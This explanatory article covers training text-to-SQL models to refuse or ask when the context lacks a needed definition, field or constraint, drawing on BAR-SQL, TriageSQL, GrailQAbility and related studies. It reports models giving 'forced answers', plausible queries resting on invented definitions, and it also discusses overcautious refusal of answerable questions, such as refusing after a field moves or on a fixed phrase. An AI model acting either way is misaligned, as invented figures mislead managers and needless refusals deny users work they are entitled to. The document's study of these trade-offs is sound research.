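# Training language models to refuse when the context lacks a definition they need

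## How a model answers questions from a schema and a set of definitions

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Many people who need figures from a company's database cannot write SQL, but a large language model can write it for them. A sales manager types a question, the model writes a query, the database runs it, and the manager gets a number or a small table. The result is right only if the model has the company's own definitions of terms like "lead" or "active user". When the prompt leaves out a definition, models often invent one. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to refuse in such cases and to name the missing definition.

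Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define the task formally. The input is a question *q* and a schema *S*, which is the description of the database's tables and fields. The output is the query that the model rates most probable given both:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

This is the standard formulation, but it has no separate term for the company's definitions and no option to answer "This cannot be computed." Because the maximum is taken over queries, the result is always a query, even when the best one is poor.

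Working systems put more than the schema into the prompt. Tian, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto built BAR-SQL, a method that trains one small model both to write queries and to decline to write them (*Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, 2026). Their prompt contains the table structures, the metric definitions (rules for computing each business figure from the fields), general business rules, a list mapping names to fields, and a worked example. One of the business rules is that a question without a date refers to the current year. All of this, together with the user's question, makes up the context.

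The model's answers depend heavily on the definitions. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that answers most of its staff's data questions. It gives counting active users as a typical difficulty, because the answer depends on which actions make a user active, whether fraudulent accounts count, and what period is covered. On the company's internal tests, the agent's accuracy never exceeded 21% without written guides to the data and stayed above 95% with them. Those guides also contain procedures and warnings, so we can't attribute the whole gap to definitions. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, report a similar problem across 70,000 datasets, where near-identical tables differ in whether they include logged-out users.

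Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, ran a cleaner comparison. They asked three models the same 100 questions about a retail dataset, first with the schema alone and then with an added 4-kilobyte document of definitions and conventions. Accuracy was between 45.5% and 50.5% with the schema alone and about 68% for all three models with the document, which still left nearly a third of the answers wrong. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions and benefits from this result, but the paired design is sound and they published the code and data.

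### A running example

The following illustration is adapted from BAR-SQL, with simpler tables and invented data. A manager at a car company asks:

"How many net new leads did the L9 series bring in during March, by province?"

A lead is a potential customer who has made contact, and the L9 is one of the company's car series. The table `leads` has one row per enquiry:

| customer_account_id | month_id | series_name | province_id | is_net_leads |
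|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 202503 | L9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001 | 202503 | L9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001 | 202503 | L9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1002 | 202503 | L9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1003 | 202503 | L9 | 2 | 1 |
| 1004 | 202503 | L9 | 2 | 1 |
| 1005 | 202503 | L9 | 2 | 1 |
| 1006 | 202503 | L9 | 2 | 0 |
| 1007 | 202503 | L6 | 1 | 1 |

The table `area` gives the provinces their names:

| province_id | province_name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Jiangsu |
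| 2 | Zhejiang |

Series and province are dimensions, meaning fields that people use to filter or group the data. The context also contains this metric definition:

> Net new leads: count the distinct values of `customer_account_id` in rows where `is_net_leads` = 1. A question about this metric must specify a car series.

Taking 2025 as the current year, the correct query is:

```sql
SELECT a.province_name,
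       COUNT(DISTINCT l.customer_account_id) AS net_new_leads
FROM leads AS l
JOIN area AS a ON l.province_id = a.province_id
WHERE l.series_name = 'L9'
  AND l.month_id = '202503'
  AND l.is_net_leads = 1
GROUP BY a.province_name;
```

The `JOIN` line attaches a province name to each enquiry. The `WHERE` lines keep only L9 enquiries from March that carry the flag, and `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` counts each customer once. The result is 2 leads for Jiangsu and 3 for Zhejiang. Customer 1001 enquired three times but counts as one lead. Customers 1006 and 1007 are excluded because 1006 lacks the flag and 1007 was interested in a different car.

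Small changes to this example call for quite different responses:

| Variant | Change | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| A | `series_name` is absent from the schema | Refuse, and name the missing series field |
| B | The definition of net new leads is absent | Refuse, and name the missing definition |
| C | `province_name` has moved from `area` into `leads` | Write a query, now without the join |
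| D | The user's question omits "the L9 series" | Ask which car series the user means |

Variants A, C and D closely follow cases in the BAR-SQL training data. Variant B differs slightly, because Tian and colleagues ask about a metric that the context never defined, such as "high-intent leads".

Variant C is there because an unfamiliar schema is no reason to refuse. Everything the question needs is still in the context, and the query actually gets shorter:

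```sql
SELECT province_name,
       COUNT(DISTINCT customer_account_id) AS net_new_leads
FROM leads
WHERE series_name = 'L9'
  AND month_id = '202503'
  AND is_net_leads = 1
GROUP BY province_name;
```

A model that had only learned by rote to look up provinces in `area` would get this wrong, either by writing the old join or by reporting the province field as missing.

In variant D, the company's knowledge is complete, but the user's request leaves out a detail the model needs. The obvious response is to ask for it, though some systems eventually guess. The agent that Xu and colleagues describe asks when instructions are unclear, and if nobody replies, it applies a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question with no dates. A default is harder to justify for the car series because the company's rule requires the user to specify the series.

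### A forced answer to variant B

With the definition gone, the field `is_net_leads` remains in the table, and its name gives away half the rule. A model could easily write this:

```sql
SELECT a.province_name,
       COUNT(*) AS net_new_leads
FROM leads AS l
JOIN area AS a ON l.province_id = a.province_id
WHERE l.series_name = 'L9'
  AND l.month_id = '202503'
  AND l.is_net_leads = 1
GROUP BY a.province_name;
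```

This is a forced answer: a query that the model produces although the context does not support one. It differs from the correct query in a single expression. `COUNT(*)` counts rows, so it counts enquiries where the company counts customers. Other guesses are just as easy to write, and every one of them runs:

| Rule in the query | Jiangsu | Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct customers with the flag (correct) | 2 | 3 |
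| Enquiries with the flag (the forced answer above) | 4 | 3 |
| All enquiries | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct customers, flag ignored | 2 | 4 |

The forced answer puts Jiangsu ahead, but Zhejiang brought in more new customers. A manager relying on it to decide where to spend the advertising budget would pick the wrong province.

Zhejiang's figure is correct only because no flagged customer there enquired twice. If that were true of every province, the whole table would be correct even though the query is wrong. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark for detecting errors in the meaning of generated queries, counts such cases as errors because the result may not hold once the data change.

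Variant A is slightly less likely to produce an unnoticed mistake, because a database can detect a missing field but not a wrong formula. If the model still filters by `series_name`, the database returns an error because the field does not exist. But if the model drops the filter without saying so, it counts customers for every series and gives the wrong answer of 3 and 3.

### Why people miss the wrong number

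The forced answer above shows the manager two provinces and two small whole numbers, computed from the company's real records, under the heading `net_new_leads`. That heading is the model's own label for whatever it decided to count, and the result doesn't show the assumption that went wrong. A false sentence would at least make a claim that a reader could compare with other knowledge. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, considers such an answer worse than a query that fails, because it looks authoritative. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, add that the model's output here is a program, which can corrupt later reports without anyone noticing.

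People can miss these errors even when they are paying attention. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL 12 database tasks each. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL tool running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ten wrote their queries by hand. The tool's users submitted 65 wrong answers, 34 of them from queries that ran cleanly and returned a plausible result. The other group submitted 43, including 26 from such queries.

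One task asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and everyone else with that surname. The query returned 39, a plausible count, instead of the correct 21.

Participants' sense of success was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. The 11 people with usable audio recordings voiced satisfaction during 98 tasks, and 36 of those tasks ended in a wrong answer. Neither group was detectably more often correct on these tasks than on the rest.

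People writing SQL by hand also made silent errors, so the problem is not unique to language models. Every task came with a hint naming the relevant fields and operations, so the study did not test missing definitions. It shows that people who can read a query and have been told what to look for still miss errors in queries that run. A manager who can't read the query and has no hint is probably worse off, though the study did not include such users.

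Answers can be even harder to check when they arrive in chat. Peng and Zhao (2026), drawing on experience at Anthropic, write in *Self-service data analytics in Slack* that a colleague who receives one or two figures without the trend lines and neighbouring metrics of a dashboard is likely to accept a confident wrong answer. Anthropic attaches a note on sources to each answer and requires human approval for figures that go to leadership, but still reports no robust solution to plausible errors that nobody questions.

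Software around the model can catch some mistakes. Pillai built a system that checks each query against approved definitions and access rules before running it. Across four models, no query broke the rules on required filters or which rows a user may see. But refusing an undefined metric depended on the model's judgement, and even the strongest model sometimes got it wrong. Training tries to improve that judgement.

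### Training a model to respond differently

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt with the response the developers want, and training makes that response more probable, one piece of text at a time. For variant B, the example response would be a refusal that names the definition of net new leads as missing. Supervised fine-tuning works well for teaching a format and a range of behaviours, but the model trains only on good responses and gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

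A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. In BAR-SQL, one pair of tags encloses the trace and another encloses the answer, so a program can separate them. In a trace for variant B, the model might go through the fields in `leads`, write that no rule in the context defines net new leads, and conclude that the query is not possible.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This suits text-to-SQL well because the program can run the model's query and compare the result with a known correct query's result. Dave and colleagues report that such methods emerged in 2025 and that many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards now use them. But variant B has no correct query to compare with, so the developers need another way to score a refusal.

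GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning method in BAR-SQL. For each prompt the model writes 16 responses, and each response *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The method then measures how far that reward lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the 16 rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose that four responses to variant B correctly refuse and earn 1, while the other twelve force an answer and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each forced answer about −0.58. Training then makes refusals more likely and forced answers less likely. If none of the 16 responses is a refusal, training has no refusal to reinforce, which is a good reason to start with supervised fine-tuning, as Tian and colleagues do.

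Training on deliberate deletions means taking a question that the context can answer, removing a field or definition that the answer depends on, and teaching the model to reply that this particular item is missing. If the training data also contain the same question with the item in place and a query as the correct response, the model can't tell from the question's wording whether to write a query or refuse, and has to use the rest of the context to decide.

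## When a question cannot be answered from the context

Before developers can train a model to refuse when the context falls short, they need a test for when it does. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, give a compact one, which they use to train models to judge a problem before solving it. Most of their training problems are mathematical, but the definition carries over to databases. Write *q* for the question, *c* for everything else in the context, and *F*(*c*, *q*) for the set of answers to *q* that *c* supports. The question is answerable if that set has exactly one member:

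$$|\mathcal{F}(c, q)| = 1$$

If the set is empty or has several members, the question is under-specified and the model should abstain. Abstaining means giving any response that doesn't commit to an unsupported answer, such as saying that the problem needs another premise.

For databases, it is easier to count queries than answers. The same query can be written in many ways in SQL, so *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala et al., 2026) treats two queries as different only if their results could differ for some possible contents of the database. Counting enquiries and counting customers are therefore different queries, even if they happen to give the same number for a particular province.

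A question is answerable if the context supports an answer, even an incorrect one. For example, if the prompt contains last year's rule for net new leads, the question is still answerable, but the answer will be wrong. This definition lets developers label a question without knowing the right figure.

In the car example, the original question and variant C, where the province name has moved to another table, each have one supported query. In variant A, no remaining field identifies the car series, so no query can select the L9 and the set of supported queries is empty.

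Variant D, where the user forgets to name a series, has one query for each series. The small example table therefore gives two queries, one for the L9 and one for the L6. The real inventory that Tian and colleagues use lists 112 series.

It is harder to count the valid queries for Variant B, where the context doesn't define net new leads. There are arguably none, because no rule in the context makes any query correct, or many, because many rules are compatible with the remaining context. Gu and colleagues don't have to choose between these counts, since neither is exactly one. Sullutrone and colleagues do, because they call a question unanswerable if it has no valid queries and ambiguous if it has two or more. They classify questions with missing company knowledge as unanswerable. Yet they call a question about "my department" ambiguous when the user's department is unknown, because each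 possible user gives one valid query. By the same reasoning, each possible definition of net new leads gives one valid query, which would make Variant B ambiguous.

A more useful way to tell variant B from variant D is by who can supply the missing information. The manager knows which car the question was about, but may well not know whether the company counts customers or enquiries, and the manager's guess is hardly better than the model's.

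A similar definition comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. One of their examples is the question "What sport does Mia play?" with documents about two Mias, one from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it answers the question whichever Mia the user means. Gu and colleagues' set would have two members, so they would call the question under-specified.

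Variant D has the same structure, since the tables hold the answer for every series but the model still can't determine which one to give. Sufficient context in this sense roughly means that there is no knowledge deficit, but a question is answerable only if it also picks out one answer.

### Kinds of gap and what to do about them

Knowing that the count is not one doesn't tell the model how to respond. That depends on what is wrong:

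| Kind of problem | Example from the car data | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | Net new leads, with no definition in the context | Refuse, and name the missing definition |
| Ambiguous question | "How has the L9 done recently?" | Ask which figure and which period |
| Omitted constraint | Net new leads, with no car series in the question | Ask for the series |
| Missing data value | L9 leads for a month that has no rows | Run the query and report that no records match |
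| False premise | "How far was Jiangsu ahead of Zhejiang?" | Correct it: Zhejiang was ahead, 3 to 2 |
| Request outside the database | "Why do people in Zhejiang prefer the L9?" | Explain that the data hold no reasons, and offer a figure they do hold |

Two of these cases, ambiguous requests and omitted constraints, call for different questions to the user. Tian and colleagues create ambiguous examples by making a precise request vague, such as by replacing "Inner Mongolia" with "northern province" or a date with "recently". The target response asks the user to specify the time range and the indicator. For an omitted constraint, the model uses its reasoning trace to compare the user's question with the rule for the metric, identifies the missing parameter that the rule requires, and asks only for that.

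If a business rule defined "recently" as the last 30 days, the question would be answerable, so the problem could also be described as a missing definition. The distinction matters little in practice, because the user can say what period they meant.

When a data value is missing, the context still contains every field and rule the model needs, and exactly one query is correct, but that query returns nothing. The model usually can't predict this, because a schema lists fields but not their contents. It should also report the result carefully, because "no rows for April" may mean that nobody enquired or that nobody has loaded April's data yet. Tian and colleagues discard every seed query that returns an empty result, so their standard examples never include a correct query that returns nothing.

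The formal definition handles questions with false premises poorly. Strictly, no number answers "How far was Jiangsu ahead?", so the set of answers is empty, just as in variant A. But refusing would be unhelpful, because the context contains everything the model needs to correct the manager, though it must run a query first to discover the mistake.

### Two earlier classifications

Researchers had sorted unanswerable database questions well before the current interest in refusal training. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced TriageSQL, a benchmark of 390,000 questions with five types of input, and proposed a response for each type. An answerable question goes to the model that writes queries. Small talk and requests for opinions are "improper", and the system should reply with a tutorial. If a question is ambiguous, the system should point out the unclear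 part and ask about it. If a question requires external knowledge, the system should work out what information is missing. The fifth type, "non-SQL", covers input that the query-writing systems of the time could not handle, and the system should recognise its limits.

Many of the external-knowledge questions were made by removing columns. For example, "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?" requires external knowledge once the "nation" column is removed. Some answerable questions also had columns removed, but only ones the correct query did not use, so that a classifier could not succeed just by noticing an incomplete schema.

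This control made the task much harder. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model of the period, to classify the questions. On development data, its F1 score for external-knowledge questions was 0.74 without the control examples and 0.49 with them. F1 combines the share of flagged questions that belong to a category with the share of that category's questions that are flagged. On the final test, RoBERTa recognised only 45% of external-knowledge questions and 9% of ambiguous ones, though its training data included fewer than a thousand ambiguous examples.

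A more recent classification has eight categories. Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, wrote 80 questions, ten per category, for a cancer-research database with 25 tables. GPT-4o drafted the questions and the researchers selected from them. Four categories concern things the database can't provide:

- **Non-SQL:** why the TP53 gene causes cancer in only some patients.
- **Columns missing:** the 3D structure of a protein, which no column records.
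- **Values missing:** genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues".
- **Out of domain:** biomarkers that featured in the 2023 Nobel Prize research.

The other four are kinds of ambiguity. A request for a gene's "score" could refer to several columns, and "genes linked to growth" could match several values. "What are the genes that cause it?" depends on an earlier conversation. "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" gives no criterion for reliability.

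Saxer and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, a set of rules and worked examples instead of training it. They scored it on whether it replied "unanswerable question" to each of the 80 questions. The best prompt reached an accuracy of about 0.8. It was nearly perfect on non-SQL questions, missing columns and out-of-domain requests. Accuracy was only 0.5 on missing values, which is unsurprising because the prompt showed the model the schema but not the data. Column ambiguity was the worst category, at 0.3, because the model tended to find one column that fitted and write a query for it. Each category had only ten questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

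Giving the same reply to every unanswerable question makes scoring easy, but that reply is wrong for more than half of the categories. The model should ask the user a question in the four kinds of ambiguity, and respond with a query when a value is missing. The web interface that Saxer and colleagues built handles these cases better than their benchmark does, because it adds an explanation and suggests how to improve the question.

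The two classifications also disagree with each other:

| The question... | Zhang and colleagues | Saxer and colleagues | Supported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs a column that the schema lacks | External knowledge | Columns missing | None |
| asks about row order or column names | Non-SQL | No category | One, if the system can read them |
| matches no rows | No category | Values missing | One, with an empty result |
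| uses a vague word such as "good" | Ambiguous | Operator ambiguous | Several |
| uses a metric that nobody has defined | External knowledge or ambiguous | No clear category | None, or one per possible rule |

The term "non-SQL" is especially easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues use it partly for reasonable questions about the table itself, such as which team comes first on the chart, while Saxer and colleagues use it for requests that need an explanation. A detection rate for one therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for the other. Neither classification has a category for false premises, although the Martian tissues example is close to one.

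The last row of the table matters most here because it is variant B. Neither classification has a proper place for it because both assume a prompt with a schema and no metric definitions, and a definition can only be missing from a context that would normally include it. Sullutrone and colleagues, whose prompts can include such knowledge, do separate missing knowledge from missing fields. Their example is a request for letter grades when nothing maps the numbers to letters.

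### Hard cases

Deleting an item from the context does not always make a question unanswerable. If `month_id` is removed from the `leads` table but the date of each enquiry remains, a query can still compute the month. Some quantities can also be computed without a definition of their own. If the manager asks what share of the L9's net new leads in March came from Zhejiang, the context does not define "share", but it is one defined count divided by another, in this case 3 out of 5, or 60%. Tian and colleagues treat such questions as answerable, for example one asking how many percentage points a share of leads rose between two years.

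A question about "lead conversion rate" can be answered only if the context defines which customers belong in the denominator and how long they have to buy a car before they count as lost.

Under Joren and colleagues' rule, which works for both examples, a model may combine facts from the context but may not invent the connection between them. For example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York does not show where Bob was born. It would if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

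Company data contain many fields whose names nearly match the term in a question. The name list in Tian and colleagues' prompt settles some of these cases, such as by linking "Outreach" to a field called `first_leads_channel_tag_name`. Such an entry lets the context support one query. Without it, the model has to judge whether the two names refer to the same thing.

Matching "province" to the column `province_name` is reasonably safe, but matching "net new leads" to `is_net_leads` is not, because the flag doesn't specify whether to count customers or enquiries. A useful test is whether one company could plausibly keep both items with different meanings.

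In the TriageSQL data, the question "Who is the coach of UCLA?" is asked of a table with one column for the season coach and another for the interim head coach. The question is ambiguous because either column could answer it. If the season coach column is removed, only the interim column is left, and a model may treat the question as answerable and give the interim coach's name, even though the user probably wanted the season coach.

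**Values can reveal a field's meaning.** If `series_name` were called `c_17`, but the prompt included a few sample rows with the values L6 and L9, the model could reasonably conclude that the column holds car series. Helwig (2026) tested how far such inference goes in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*. He removed the column names from public databases, had systems reconstruct the columns' meaning from their contents, and compared the results with documentation that other people had written. The score is roughly the share of the documentation's content words that a system recovered.

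A language model alone gave a meaning for 94% of 680 columns and scored 0.223. Helwig's system, which combines a model with automatic checks on the values, gave one for only 42% and scored 0.475 on those. Its advantage came from being selective about which columns it described, since on the 283 columns that both described, its descriptions were no better than the model's. Column names carry most of the meaning. In a control run, the model alone scored 0.752 with the names visible and 0.074 without them.

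Helwig also distinguishes between identifying the type of data in a column and knowing what the data means, a distinction that applies directly to metric definitions. Some values have a checksum, a digit or two that a program can verify. If every value in a column passes the check for international bank account numbers, the column almost certainly contains them, but that doesn't show whose accounts they are or what the company uses them for. His system therefore caps its confidence at 0.85 for a checksum and at 0.90 for documentation that states the meaning outright.

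Variant A might be recoverable if the field is still there under an opaque name, but variant B is not. A column of ones and zeros could be any flag, and even if a model identified it correctly, the values would not show that the company counts each customer once.

### Terms with a usual meaning

"Net new leads" has no standard formula, so a model has little basis for calculating it without the company's rule. "Revenue" has a usual meaning that the model can apply even when the prompt doesn't define the term, which leaves open whether it should refuse or answer and state its assumption.

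The argument for answering runs like this:

1. The manager wants a usable figure, and people who say "revenue" usually mean income from sales.
2. The model knows this meaning.
3. Models have to rely on such knowledge anyway, because no context defines every word.
4. If the response states the assumption, the manager can correct it.

The third premise is hard to deny, and Joren and colleagues rely on it in one of their examples. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, a reader can tell that he lives in France, but only if they know that no train runs there from Texas. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers whenever the context and its own knowledge are together sufficient.

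Not everyone draws the line there. *TrustSQL* (2024), a benchmark of reliability in text-to-SQL, lists "Find me patients born after WWII" among the questions that require a model to be able to abstain, because part of the answer lies outside the database. As a general policy this seems too strict. The date of the war is the same for every hospital, and a model that refused would irritate its users for almost no gain in safety. (One could still argue over May or September 1945, which is a good reason to state the date used.)

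Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniKnow*, make the case for using the model's knowledge more systematically. They cross what the model knows with what the context supplies:

| | Context has the relevant information | Context lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows an answer** | Follow the context, even where it conflicts | Answer from the model's own knowledge |
| **Model does not know** | Follow the context | Abstain |

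Whether an undefined "revenue" belongs in the top right cell of this scheme depends on what counts as knowing. Kim and colleagues ask the model each question ten times without context, and count it as knowing the answer if at least seven responses are correct. For a manager's question, the correct answer is the company's own rule. A model would pass that test only if the company happened to use the textbook rule, and the model cannot determine whether it does.

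There is better evidence that refusing on every insufficient context would lose correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested, now two generations old, answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. In some cases, the question had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In others, the model filled in a missing fact from memory or picked the right reading of an ambiguous question, or the automatic rater had mislabelled the context. The researchers think the main explanation is knowledge the models had from training.

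For that reason, the result carries over poorly to company data. The questions were about films, sports and other public topics that a model could have read about. A company's internal rule for revenue is unlikely to be in any training data.

The argument for refusing starts from the same request and reads it differently:

1. The manager is asking for the figure that this company calls revenue.
2. Companies compute it differently: before or after refunds, with or without tax, by order date or by delivery date.
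3. Knowing the usual meaning does not tell the model which of these rules applies.
4. A stated assumption gives weak protection, because readers may not recognise it as wrong, and the number can travel without the note.

Ipeirotis and Zheng's study of SQL users gives the fourth premise some support: people who could read the queries still submitted plausible wrong results. But the study did not test stated assumptions, and a sentence such as "revenue here includes refunded orders" is easier to check than a query. A finance manager would probably notice if that assumption were wrong, though someone preparing slides at the end of the day might not.

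The main question is whether common knowledge narrows the options to one. Formally, this means asking whether *F*(*c* ∪ *k*, *q*) has a single member, where *k* is what any competent person would know regardless of employer. It very nearly does for patients born after the war, but not for revenue, because *k* includes the fact that companies define it differently. The argument for refusing is stronger here, because its second and third premises are true of most business metrics and the only reply is that the manager can object afterwards.

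Training a model to refuse can also reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. Kim and colleagues compared methods on small open models. Methods that trained or instructed the model to abstain did better when neither the model nor the context had the answer, but worse when the model knew the answer and the context didn't help. Their own method used equal shares of training examples for each combination of whether the model knew the answer and whether the context contained it. It produced the best results overall but did not remove this trade-off. When they raised the share of abstention examples above a quarter, the model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

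A middle course is to refuse the calculation but offer the usual rule for approval: "The context has no definition of revenue. Should I sum paid orders after refunds?" Helwig's system includes this option, so it can answer, ask for confirmation first, or refuse. In a test on databases with their names partly or wholly removed, 86% of the answers it gave outright were correct, compared with 41% of those it would have held for confirmation and only one of the 159 it refused. The answers in the middle group were worth keeping but too unreliable to present as fact, and roughly the same is true of a textbook definition of revenue.

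Asking someone to confirm a definition helps only if they know it. A manager who doesn't can pass the question to the data team, who can then add the definition to the context for everyone. Tian and colleagues use the example of "high-intent leads", which has no usual formula, so it offers little guidance on conventional terms such as revenue. Developers who delete the definition of a conventional term and label the result as a refusal are taking a side in this dispute, and the model will learn to refuse in such cases.

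## How deletions turn answerable questions into training examples

A deletion example starts as a question that the context can answer. If nobody has confirmed that, a refusal might be right even without the deletion. Most of the work in BAR-SQL's data recipe therefore goes into producing sound questions, and the deletion is a small edit at the end.

### Building the answerable questions

Tian and colleagues started with an inventory of 832 entries: 143 expressions of time, 111 business metrics, 34 provinces, 370 cities, 62 brands and 112 car series. Each entry maps to a fixed fragment of SQL, so a given province always becomes the same filter. They built 1,575 templates, each listing the kinds of entry that a question combines. Randomly filling a template of time, series, metric and grouping might give "2025, Li Auto L6, leads, by month".

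A language model turns the filled template into a question that a manager might ask. The model is given the full context and may vary the request, so this one could become a question about the lead count in every month, the best month or the top three. A model then writes three queries for the question, each independently and from the same prompt. Tian and colleagues keep the question only if all three queries agree.

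This filter is good at removing questions that the context leaves open, because three attempts would probably not all settle on the same reading of a rule that has two. Agreement is weaker evidence that the query is correct, since a model can misread a rule the same way three times. The filter probably also removes some hard questions, because a complicated request has many valid queries, so three attempts are less likely to match.

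Tian and colleagues then run each remaining query on a database like the company's own. They discard queries that fail, return nothing or break a business rule, and people inspect a sample of the rest.

They call the surviving question-query pairs "seeds". The training set has about 20,000 examples in eight categories. One category consists of seeds, and the other seven consist of modified seeds. In three of those seven, the correct response is still a query. In the other four, it is a question to the user or a refusal. For each example, a language model writes a reasoning trace that leads to the known response.

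### Deleted fields and undefined metrics

Two of these categories teach the model to refuse, and Tian and colleagues group them under the name "knowledge rejection".

"Dimension rejection" means deleting a field that the question needs. In variant A of the running example, the question asks for the test drive volume of the L9 series from 2022 to 2024. The schema no longer has a field for the car series, so the target response is that the query is not supported because no field is defined for the L9.

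In "metric rejection", the question asks for a metric that the context never defined, such as "high-intent leads", so nothing has actually been deleted. The training examples pair questions about the L9 with either a query or a refusal, but they always pair "high-intent leads" with a refusal. A model could therefore learn to refuse whenever it reads that phrase, and it might keep refusing after the company adds a definition.

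The metric examples can also be easier than they look. To show a language model how to write the reasoning traces, Tian and colleagues use a question about the conversion rate from test drives to orders, paired with a schema that records only insurance registrations. All the fields that the formula would use are missing along with the formula itself, so a model can refuse correctly without detecting that it lacks a definition.

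Variant B is harder, because all the fields are present. A program could easily make such examples from BAR-SQL's seeds by cutting a metric definition out of the prompt, but Tian and colleagues don't describe doing so. Their method therefore covers deleted fields and unknown metrics, but not the deletion of a definition that the model has used elsewhere.

### Fields that have moved

If the training data contained only intact schemas paired with queries and altered schemas paired with refusals, a model could get every example right by refusing whenever a familiar field was not in its usual place. It would then refuse answerable questions once someone reorganised the database.

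The "degenerate dimension" examples are meant to prevent this. Tian and colleagues copy a field, such as the province name, from its own table into the main one, then rewrite the correct query without the join. This is variant C, in which the model has to check whether the field exists anywhere in the schema.

How well this works depends on which fields are moved. In their printed examples, Tian and colleagues move the province and delete the car series. If the whole training set followed that pattern, a model could learn to write queries about provinces and refuse questions about series, without checking whether the context contains either field. Moving each field in some examples and deleting it in others would prevent this.

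Definitions also need answerable examples that discourage needless refusals, and BAR-SQL has no category for these. The examples could be questions that use another name for a defined metric, drawn from the aliases already listed in the prompt's definitions. The test drive target, for example, is also called "test drive count target". A model that refused because it didn't recognise the alias would be making the same mistake as one that refused because a column had moved.

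### When a deletion leaves another route open

A question can still be answerable after a field is deleted if a query can get the same information from another field. For example, a query can compute the month from the date of an enquiry. If a product code also contained the car series, a query could still select the L9 after `series_name` was deleted, and the training example would teach the model to refuse a question it could answer.

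BAR-SQL runs two automatic checks on the seed before the deletion, an execution check and a check that three queries agree. Tian and colleagues don't describe checking afterward that the altered context supports no query.

Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, worked with knowledge bases, which store facts as links between things, such as "C. Manning works at Stanford". A question-answering system for a knowledge base translates the question into a logical form, which is a formal query like one written in SQL. Patidar and colleagues took GrailQA, a large set of answerable questions about the public knowledge base Freebase, and deleted parts of Freebase until a third of the questions no longer had an answer. The resulting dataset, GrailQAbility, has 50,507 questions.

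The items in a knowledge base depend on one another, so Patidar and colleagues deleted them in a fixed order and removed whatever depended on each one:

| Order | Item deleted | Example | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entity type | Research area | All relations attached to the type, and entities that have no other type |
| 2 | Relation | "Located in" | All facts that use the relation |
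| 3 | Entity | R. Socher | All facts about the entity |
| 4 | Fact | C. Manning works at Stanford | Nothing |

The same dependence exists in a company's context. If a developer deletes the definition of the `series_name` field but leaves a worked example that filters by it, the field's name still appears in the prompt, and the model may reasonably use it.

Many questions have several answers. If the question is "Who works at Stanford?", deleting one fact removes one person from the list and leaves the rest. Patidar and colleagues therefore changed each question's query so it also returned the chain of facts behind each answer. They removed an answer when a deletion broke its chain, and labelled the question unanswerable only when no answers were left.

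They gave rarer types and relations a higher chance of deletion, because real knowledge bases are less likely to lack well-known items. Entities and facts all had the same chance. They deleted only items used by a question that was still valid, since other deletions would not have made any more questions unanswerable, and stopped when deleting each of the four kinds of item had made 8.25% of the questions unanswerable. The preference for deleting rare items makes sense for companies as well. A company has probably written down its rule for revenue, but perhaps not the rule for a metric that only one team uses.

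GrailQAbility has two labels for unanswerable questions. "No knowledge" means that no valid logical form exists because the knowledge base lacks something the query would have to mention. This is close to a knowledge deficit. "No answer" means that a valid logical form exists but returns nothing, as when a manager asks about a month that has no rows. The test set has 2,162 "no knowledge" questions and 1,196 "no answer" questions.

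The check on answer chains follows only the original query, so it could miss a different query that reaches the same answer through other relations. For instance, if a knowledge base recorded both "teacher of" and "student of", deleting one would leave the other. Patidar and colleagues partly allow for this with a second, lenient score, which also gives credit for the answer from the undamaged knowledge base.

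Some of the answers that earned this credit were poor substitutes. One question asks which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. It had seven answers before the relation for league systems was deleted. A model then searched for leagues that play the same sport and returned 152, including one of the original seven. The model forced an answer, and the overlap doesn't show that the question was still answerable.

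### Correct refusals for the wrong reason

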